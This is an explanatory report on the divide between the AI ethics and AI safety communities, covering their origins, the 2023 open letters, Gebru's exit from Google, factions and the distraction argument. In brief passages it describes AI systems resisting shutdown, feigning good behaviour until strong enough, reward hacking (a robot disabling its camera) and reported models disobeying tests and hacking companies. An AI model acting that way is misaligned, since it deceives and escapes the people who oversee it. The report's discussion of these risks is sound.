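# The division between AI existential risk and present-harm concerns: how it formed, what it costs and whether it has hardened

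## The two communities and what each worries about

Two communities of researchers and campaigners study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms, meaning damage that AI systems and the companies behind them already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, badly paid and traumatic work, and pollution. The AI safety community works mainly on keeping increasingly capable systems under human control, and its worst case is a catastrophe that kills everyone. Both want AI to benefit society. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that year that he had until recently thought the two names were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI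 ethics and AI safety*, calls the quip overly pointed, though truer than one might wish, and attributes the difference between the fields mostly to emphasis. He is a mathematician who has worked in both fields and considers himself closer to safety.

### Two example problems

A hiring system that rejects qualified women is a typical problem for AI ethics. Suppose a firm trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, made by managers who preferred men. The model learns which résumé features went with a job offer. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does little, because the model still gives lower scores to résumés that list a women's college or a career break, which carry much of the same information. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, counts lower ratings for "feminine-coded résumés"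 among the harms already under way. An ethics researcher asks whose decisions went into the training data, who checked the results for women before the firm bought the system, and whom a rejected applicant can hold responsible. She may also ask whether the firm should automate the choice at all.

Her remedies are only partly technical. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list participatory design (the people a system will judge help design it), institutional governance and strong regulation. Another remedy is the "model card", a short document that records what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The researchers Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru worked together on model cards, and developers now use them widely, according to Justen in *A guide to the AI tribes*.

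The standard example in AI safety is an agent, an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, with a goal its developers did not intend. In the best-known thought experiment, somebody tells an extremely capable system to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paper clips, with fatal results for people. Häggström sets out the two claims behind this scenario. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not make the machine abandon a pointless goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. The machine will make more paper clips if nobody switches it off, if it controls more resources and if nobody rewrites its instructions. It would even have a reason to pretend to behave well until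 it was strong enough to stop. Nobody has observed that whole sequence, but parts of the worry are no longer hypothetical. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs channel, mentions reports of leading models that disobeyed instructions during tests and in some cases broke out and hacked into real companies.

A safety researcher therefore asks how developers can specify what they want, how people can supervise a system that does the work better than they can, and how anyone would notice deception. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such questions into a technical programme. It covered harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (the system finds a way to score well without doing the task), supervision that keeps up with the system's abilities, safe exploration, and reliability under conditions that differ from training. Roytburg and Miller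 trace to this programme remedies including alignment (making a system's goals match what people want), control (limiting the harm a system can do whatever its goals) and interpretability (reading what goes on inside a model).

Each community can describe the other's example in its own terms. A safety researcher can say that the hiring model has a badly specified objective, because its developers wanted good hires but trained it to predict past decisions. An ethics researcher can reply that the model reproduced the inequality around it, and that a better objective would leave the firm unchanged. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls it euphemistic to describe biased hiring decisions as mere "misalignment". The science-fiction author Ted Chiang saw the paper-clip machine as a caricature of every start-up's business plan.

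### Where they disagree and what both want

The two communities emphasise different harms partly because they disagree about probability. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers generally expect continued development to eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Capability scepticism, the view that current AI systems are much weaker or less reliable than their makers say, accounts for some of that gap. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers lean utilitarian and try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give extra weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. So even if they agreed on the odds, they would disagree about how to rank a one per cent chance of extinction against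 the certain unfair treatment of a minority.

According to Bristow and colleagues, the two communities support many of the same policy proposals. Both want regulation and assessments of a system's likely impact, and both think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Both also fear that flaws built into the technology now will be hard to remove later. Roytburg and Miller add that work on transparency in one field and on interpretability in the other deals with the same opaque models. They also count broad support for a 2023 call to pause AI research as common ground. That is a stretch, because researchers of present harms criticized that year's open letter for a pause, and Bristow and colleagues begin their paper with that criticism.

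The two communities' demands differ over which activity the law should regulate. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* calls for openness about how companies develop AI, legal standards for how people use it, and a publicly run AI project to counterbalance the companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a November 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an organisation on the safety side, argues that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process. It points to the limits of campaigns against data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. It argues that companies blocked in one state or country will build in another, and that engineers can make models more capable through better algorithms without new data centres.

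### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics researchers sometimes use the term more broadly to mean a threat to the existence of a particular person or community. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans in practically all intellectual work. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, told TVW that if humanity builds one with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong".

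Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. It started with charity for people in extreme poverty and came to AI partly through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Bristow and colleagues define longtermism more loosely, as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive now. Equal weight is closer to a premise of longtermism than to the whole view, which also depends on the claims that very many people could live in the future and that choices made today can affect whether and how they do. Extinction then looks uniquely bad, because it would prevent all future flourishing.

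However, people can fear AI without being longtermists. Häggström notes that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the decisive breakthrough about thirty years away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. Someone who believes the shorter estimates can worry about AI for the sake of people now alive. He therefore wants writers to stop calling ethics concerns "near-term" and safety concerns "long-term". "Near-term" is also a poor label for ethics concerns because discrimination will not go away soon.

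"Ethics" and "safety" are hardly neutral words either. Effective altruism is an ethical doctrine, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person it singles out. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" with "election integrity", a phrase everyone supports but whose meaning depends on the speaker. This report still uses the names because the communities go by them.

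### Four meanings of polarisation

People who call this field polarised can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

People who describe a division may mean only that the two groups have different priorities. A survey asking researchers to rank risks would show this, as would a count of their papers by subject. Cancer specialists and heart specialists have different priorities and get along. Different priorities turn into rivalry when both groups draw on the same fixed pool of attention and money. The distraction argument, which holds that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms, depends on something close to this. Testing it requires evidence of what happens to one cause when the other gains attention or resources.

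A lack of joint work between the two communities is a separate matter from their differing concerns, and co-authorship records can reveal it. Roytburg and Miller measure homophily, the share of ties in a network (here joint papers) that connect members of the same group. They also look for bridge authors, whose joint papers connect two otherwise separate communities. They prefer co-authorship to citations, which are a noisier sign of engagement. A homophily figure needs a baseline, because if two equally large groups chose co-authors at random, about half of the ties would still be within a group. Even a very high figure doesn't show the cause, since people who attend different conferences rarely write papers together, whatever they think of one another.

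Hostility between the camps, which political scientists call affective polarisation, means disliking and distrusting the other group itself, not just disagreeing with its claims. To show it, a study would have to ask members of each community whether they trust the others, would work with them and believe their motives are honest. It would also have to include members who don't post online as well as those who do. Aaronson's remark is testimony that hostility exists, but it doesn't show how common it is.

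The last meaning is sorting by political party, in which opinions that could be held separately come to be held together by members of one group. A belief about uncontrollable machines has no logical connection to a belief about taxes, so if the two began to correlate, group membership would be a likely reason. Signs of sorting would include a gap between Democratic and Republican voters that widens over repeated polls, or party-line votes in legislatures. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues saw people on the left and the right on both sides of the control question, and judged that the divide had not become entirely partisan. They worry about sorting because it leaves fewer of what they call surprising validators, people who vouch for a view that their own side is expected to reject.

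These conditions can occur separately. Researchers could write almost no papers together while voters of both parties shared the same fears.

### More than two positions

Many people who argue about AI in public belong to neither the ethics nor the safety community, including those who want AI built faster. NPR published a guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, in September 2026, and Texas Public Radio (TPR) carried it during a month of resignations and calls for a slowdown. The guide sorts the debate into the groups below.

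| Group | Central view | Prominent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the tech right | AI will bring medical and economic gains, so regulation should not slow it; the tech right adds American dominance over China | Investor Marc Andreessen; former White House adviser David Sacks |
| Populist right | AI companies threaten jobs, children and traditional values | Former Trump strategist Steve Bannon; broadcaster Tucker Carlson |
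| Safety advocates ("safetyists") | Rapid development could end in catastrophe or extinction | Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Effective altruists | Humanity's long-term welfare comes first, which makes AI catastrophe a leading cause to fund | Philanthropist Holden Karnofsky; MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| AI ethics | Society should deal with the harms AI already causes | Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google |
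| AI as a normal technology | AI is powerful, but both the utopian and the dystopian stories are wrong | Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Several of these boundaries are open to dispute, especially the one between effective altruists and safety advocates. According to the TPR guide, effective altruists generally provide the money, while safety advocates do the research and campaigning. Yet the guide lists Yudkowsky, a theorist and campaigner, with the effective altruists. Justen instead draws the line between Yudkowsky's circle and the network around the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and describes persistent and sometimes bitter disputes between them. Coefficient Giving funds Justen's employer, a centre for AI journalism, so he has both an inside view and a stake.

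One such dispute is over whether to race to superintelligence. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, separates people who want their own company or country to get there first, and safely, from people who want nobody to race. He writes that the racers tend to favour voluntary commitments, while their opponents favour binding standards like those for medicines, with independent experts approving systems before release. Readers replied that labelling the camps could harden them, and one declined to sign a statement against superintelligence because nobody agrees on what the word covers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *which side of the ai safety community are you in*, places most of effective altruism among the racers, and its writer gave up the effective altruist label for that reason.

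Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shows how much a person's place in the division depends on who is classifying them. The TPR guide mentions him among effective altruists. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* describes him as the leading "doomer" inside the industry, and The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* places him under "slow down". Tegmark's test put him on the other side, because no head of a leading American AI company agreed to sign the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

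The boundary of the populist right is also unclear. In September 2026, Bannon appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI. The guide includes a populist right but no populist left, so Sanders, whose demands resemble those of many safety advocates, has no group of his own.

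It is doubtful that "AI as a normal technology" is a faction. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet as normal technologies and object to treating it as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist that normal does not mean mundane. They had written about AI's present-day effects for years, which puts them close to AI ethics. Justen does not count them as a tribe because nobody holds conferences, lobbies or spends millions on the thesis.

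According to Justen, AI ethics has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that objects to most AI products and has added water use and copyright to its complaints, while AI safety has taken up job loss and concentrated power. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, fits neither community. He thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, and The Standard discusses him alongside the accelerationists. But he told an interviewer that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", which also worries many in AI ethics.

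## How the camps formed between 2014 and 2023

Both communities took shape as organised fields in 2014. That summer, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might become so much more capable than any rival that its goals would determine what happened afterwards. He concluded that people would have to work out how to control such a machine before they built it, and that they might get only one attempt.

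Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the worry about existential risk from AI to I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". When early forecasts of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and some avoided that goal because they feared losing respectability. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, attributes the revival of the worry mainly to the sober tone of Bostrom's book, remarks by celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and campaigning by groups like the Future of Life Institute. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, had also begun to produce striking results, which made bold forecasts sound less absurd.

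The ethics community grew out of a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt first held in December 2014 at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. They were concerned with decisions that machine learning already influenced, in hiring, health care and policing. The field got its best-known case in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people.

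A month later, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its running example was a cleaning robot that may switch off its own camera if its makers reward it for seeing no mess. This could happen without superintelligence, and Baum notes that the whole paper is about unintended harm from the AI of its day. Dario Amodei, its first author, told an interviewer that the same problems arise in near-term and long-term systems and that, by his account, people from both factions had praised the paper. The paper still divided the work, since it acknowledged fairness and privacy as related problems but left them to others.

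### The quarrel before chatbots

In the same month, June 2016, Kate Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in The New York Times. Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, also co-wrote a paper with Barocas for that year's fairness workshop. Her essay opened with warnings from Musk and Bostrom, which she said had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from real problems, because developers were already building sexism and racism into the systems that sort people and choose which advertisements they see. In a later passage, which Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices in the superintelligence debate were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator".

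Crawford makes two arguments in her essay. The first, that existential risk distracts from present harms, depends on facts about money and attention that she asserted without testing. The second is about who gets to define the danger. It could be right even if Bostrom's work took no money or press coverage away from present harms, since people with little experience of discrimination may well overlook it. The second argument is also more wounding, because safety researchers can't answer it with better evidence about machines.

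In October 2016, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo repeated the charge in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*, arguing that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The White House had just finished a series of workshops on AI at which, according to Baum, many speakers urged attention to short-term concerns. Crawford had helped write a report on AI's social effects for that series. Researchers of present harms then had easier access to government than those focused on existential risk, but many of them felt they had lost that advantage by 2023.

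The leading AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni also criticized fears about superintelligence, but because they thought it was far off. In 2015, Ng compared these fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016, Etzioni cited a survey in which most experts expected superintelligence to be at least 25 years away. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. Ng and Etzioni said little about discrimination and agreed with Crawford only that people should stop worrying about superintelligence.

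### Conferences of their own

Two annual conferences began in February 2018. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans, alongside one of the main AI research meetings. In New York, the organisers of the fairness workshops turned them into a full conference, now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). A conference gives researchers a place to publish work that counts towards a career and determines whom they meet. AIES took papers on both advanced AI and current systems, while FAccT kept closer to harms from systems already in use.

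The first FAccT included *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini wrote in The New York Times, in *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (2018), that as a graduate student at MIT she had put on a white mask because face-detection software couldn't find her dark-skinned face. For the study, she and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three companies' gender-classification software. The worst system misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this gap.

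*Gender Shades* also had a practical result. A 2019 follow-up audit found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps. Present-harm researchers can often check their claims this way and see whether a company has responded, but nobody could run a comparable test on a superintelligence.

### Three attempts at reconciliation

Baum (2016) proposed common ground within months of Crawford's essay, arguing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some actions would reduce both kinds of risk at once. His 2018 paper named the factions "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI. He found it ironic that the two sides disagree while sharing the principle that all lives count equally. That principle underlies opposition to racial bias in sentencing, and it is also the longtermist's reason for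 putting racial bias aside to work on extinction.

Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake, as an achievement of science. Presentists and futurists could then be allies within the first group. Together they could make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's job, do technical work that applies to systems of any strength (his example was *Concrete Problems*), and help governments build expertise that would still be useful when the technology changed. He also rewrote the opening of Crawford's essay so that it attacked scientific triumphalism instead of fear of superintelligence.

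This probably would not have satisfied Crawford, for two reasons. Baum's scheme barely covers commercial motives, though corporate power was becoming a central subject of AI ethics. He also recommended emphasising near-term issues partly because it is easier to interest AI researchers in them, and some of those researchers might later come to care about the far future. An ethics researcher could reasonably object to her subject being used to recruit people to another one.

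Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, accepted the two groups as they were and argued that each could learn from the other. They wrote that people concerned with the long term should care about current policy, research directions and collaborations, because these could significantly affect later outcomes, and that people concerned with the short term could borrow methods for forecasting and planning for contingencies. This proposal requires less change from both sides than Baum's realignment, but it leaves open what should happen when the sides compete for the same grant or the same hour of a minister's time.

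The most searching of these papers appeared at AIES. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the usual labels ran together four separate choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones.
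- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a researcher can answer one without settling the others. Biased software already in use, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. That would be a long-term effect of a present-day system, so it doesn't fit clearly under either label. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own work on the distant effects of current or moderately advanced systems, because few people were studying them.

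Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme also explains how Etzioni and Bostrom talked past each other. Etzioni thought the dispute was about when superintelligence would arrive, but the actual disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on it now. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state which choice they had in mind, set out the assumptions behind their priorities and find out the other side's reasons.

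All three papers came from people at institutes with an interest in catastrophic or long-term risk. Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute, and ÓhÉigeartaigh helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This doesn't weaken the arguments, but it means the best-known attempts at reconciliation came mostly from one side. The papers also treated the conflict as largely a misunderstanding among researchers, but the next rupture centred on a technology company.

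### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. With the linguists Emily M. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about large language models, the systems that later powered ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text by training on enormous quantities of it. The paper called them stochastic parrots because they string words together according to how often the words occur together, without reference to meaning.

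Earlier studies, such as *Gender Shades*, had mostly found a fault in a product. The new paper traced many faults to one decision, to make models ever larger. Training a larger model takes more electricity, and the authors pointed out that the people most exposed to climate change, such as those on low-lying islands, would get little from products built mainly for English speakers. A larger model also needs more text, so developers collect it in bulk from the internet, where young men from rich countries write a disproportionate share. Filters meant to remove obscenity can also remove the conversations of gay and transgender people. The resulting collections are too big to document properly, which makes it hard to hold the builder responsible for what is in them. Only wealthy institutions can afford such training, so a few of them decide which systems exist.

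The energy figures were the weakest part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." The paper cited an estimate that a single development run emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which Google researchers later argued was too high by a factor of 88. The paper's argument about who is harmed and who benefits doesn't depend on that number. It recommended weighing the costs before building a model, and spending money on carefully chosen and documented data rather than on more data.

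Google objected to the paper before it was published, and by early December 2020 Gebru no longer worked there. Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff that he later published. He wrote that Google received the paper for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google declined and accepted what Dean called her decision to resign.

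Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it, without giving her a proper chance to answer the criticism. She offered to remove her name if the company explained how it had reached its decision. If it would not, she proposed discussing a leaving date after her holiday. While she was away, Google sent her a message accepting a resignation she had never submitted and ending her employment at once. In the same message, Google objected to an email she had sent to a staff group for women and their allies, in which she criticised the company's record on diversity.

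Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions and that Google refused them. They disagree about whether her offer to discuss leaving was a resignation and whether the review was routine. Colleagues disputed Dean's account of the review, saying that Google often approved papers at much shorter notice. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared at FAccT the next month, and Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) at the end of that year.

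The safety community had no part in this dispute, and the paper contains no argument about extinction, but the dispute still affected relations between the camps. Many ethics researchers concluded that a company would tolerate criticism only until it touched the main product, and some leading safety researchers were building the same kind of product. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, before he left to co-found Anthropic. To Gebru's supporters, people who feared powerful AI and also scaled it up looked like part of the problem.

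### Two factions on the eve of ChatGPT

In August 2022 Vox, a general-interest publication, reported the split as an established fact. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) described one set of teams working on privacy and bias and another working on alignment, often on similar technical problems. In a passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), Piper wrote that the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers, she wrote, thought the alignment camp was obsessed with problems that might never arise and often ignorant of the work on current ones. Many alignment researchers thought that much of the ethics work at big companies was public relations, which spared the company embarrassment without changing the general course of AI development.

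Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with part of the ethics researchers' complaint about his own side, writing that some people working on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. The complaint about public relations is odd given Gebru's case, since Google lost two leaders of its ethics team over work that embarrassed it. But the case also supports the alignment researchers' larger point, because Google kept building bigger models.

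Aaronson made his remark about mutual contempt three months later. Häggström records that Aaronson also compared the camps to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival groups in a Monty Python film who share an enemy but reserve their hatred for each other. OpenAI released ChatGPT a couple of weeks after the remark.

### The open letters of 2023

An open letter can sort people in a way a research paper doesn't, because each reader must either sign all of its claims and demands or stay off the list. Those who agree with half of it have to pick a side in public. Bristow and colleagues date the tension between the communities to several years before 2023, but they think the letters, together with press coverage and social media, made it much more visible.

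*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's page is dated 22 March and lists 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. The letter didn't ask for a halt to all AI work, and the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that systems already on the market could stay there.

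Musk signed the letter, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The Decoder also noted the signatures of three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Marcus clearly crossed the divide between the camps, since he thought these systems unreliable and still wanted a pause. Someone can fear a technology because it works too well or because companies are selling it before it works. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, pranksters had added the names of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, and the institute began to verify signatures.

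The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the letter, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Musk did sign, and *Doomsday to Utopia*, a Washington Post guide reprinted by ITPro Today, mentions the suspicion that he wanted time for a laboratory of his own to catch up.

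The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support, and the paper's authors were furious. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. On 31 March the four authors replied jointly through Gebru's organisation. DAIR (2023) accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. It argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the public trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. The four wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists,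 gig workers and those who filter traumatic material out of AI output.

They went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media and the concentration of power. The letter's signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and proposed watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic. In DAIR's reply, they also endorsed the watermarks and the letter's line that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Their charge was fair on exploited workers and stolen data.

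Both documents call for regulation and for holding companies accountable, and the reply never argues that the laboratories should continue training. The documents differ mostly on which danger justifies the rules and who should write them. Sætra (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommends separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. The exchange shows why that is hard, since DAIR's objection to the politics rested on its belief that the risk was imaginary.

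No major laboratory paused. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When an interviewer asked him about colleagues who had raised concerns before him, he said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Bristow and colleagues list that remark among the ethics community's grievances, along with the complaint that companies had punished people for raising concerns about present harms. Hinton, by contrast, had left by choice and to worldwide attention.

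On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It proposed no policy, and its organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could sign together. Hundreds did, among them Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Critics were bound to notice that the heads of the leading laboratories signed this statement, which required nothing of them, after staying away from a letter that would have stopped their work for half a year, though that doesn't prove they were insincere.

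LeCun rejected the statement, writing that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. The researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* did not sign it either. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied to critics that societies can manage several risks at once, and he named systemic bias and misinformation as urgent.

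Some signatories were hard to assign to a camp. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a 2024 article in Jacobin, the AI professor Sam Bowman had done research to detect and reduce algorithmic bias and reviewed papers for the main AI ethics conference. He had also called for more work on safety and warned colleagues against understating what language models can do. Bruce Schneier also signed, but wrote on his blog two days later that he didn't believe AI threatened human extinction. He said he had meant that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk worth taking seriously. The press had reported the statement as a warning of extinction, so people who read only the headlines would have grouped him with people he disagreed with.

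Nature responded in late June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It gave the ethics side's position the authority of a leading scientific journal, seven years after Crawford and Calo had argued much the same in its pages. The editors mainly argued that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race for it, which benefits technology companies, and allow a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion of risk while other communities are left out. The editorial offered little evidence that the warnings had crowded out work on present harms.

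Its demands were less divisive than its title. The editors wanted companies to test systems thoroughly before release and give the full data to independent regulators, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, favours the same approach.

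## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics kept making the distraction argument after Nature's editorial, though hardly anyone had tested it yet. Alex Hanna and Emily M. Bender's 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, names wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat from AI. Britain's House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

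The argument was still popular in 2026. The science writer Philip Ball made it in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse, though he had signed the pause letter.

### The argument in four premises

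Most people who make the argument state only its conclusion. It needs roughly these premises, and evidence could count against any of them.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Attention, money and legislative time are limited | The total that goes to AI problems grows when warnings spread, so one cause can gain without another losing |
| Warnings of extinction take a share | Extinction barely appears in counts of news stories, grants or hearings |
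| That share would otherwise go to present harms | Present harms hold steady or gain when extinction gets more attention, or the attention comes from subjects unrelated to AI |
| AI companies gain from the shift | Warnings bring companies stricter rules, or companies try to play the warnings down |

The third premise is the hardest to check, because it concerns what would have happened without the warnings. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested how the warnings might displace concern about present harms. People and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public discussion gathers around one subject. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which subjects lose attention. Someone who reads an article about extinction may otherwise have read one about facial recognition,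 or one unrelated to AI, such as an article about football.

Distraction is hard to demonstrate, as a complaint from October 2025 shows. Disconnect's *generative ai is a societal disaster* objects that a statement against superintelligence was getting a lot of press attention while a deepfake video disrupted the Irish presidential election. The two events did coincide, but Disconnect doesn't show that any reporter dropped the election to cover the statement, and a political reporter in Dublin probably wouldn't have.

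Calling extinction warnings a distraction also implies a judgement about which problem deserves attention. A newspaper that moves a reporter from biased software to extinction may be choosing well if AI might kill everyone. But if the risk is negligible, time spent on it is wasted even when nobody working on bias loses anything. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, therefore thinks the two sides should argue about the size of the risks rather than about distraction. Whether the warnings do draw attention away from present harms still matters to people who take both kinds of harm seriously, since they need to know whether helping one cause will hurt the other.

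### Testing the premises with public examples

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from the Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and press reports of what Gebru and others had said. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. For each of these four effects, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

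Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry about what might come next. They attribute the executives' prominence to their existing money and influence. They add that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, so it would be unusual for an industry to exaggerate its own.

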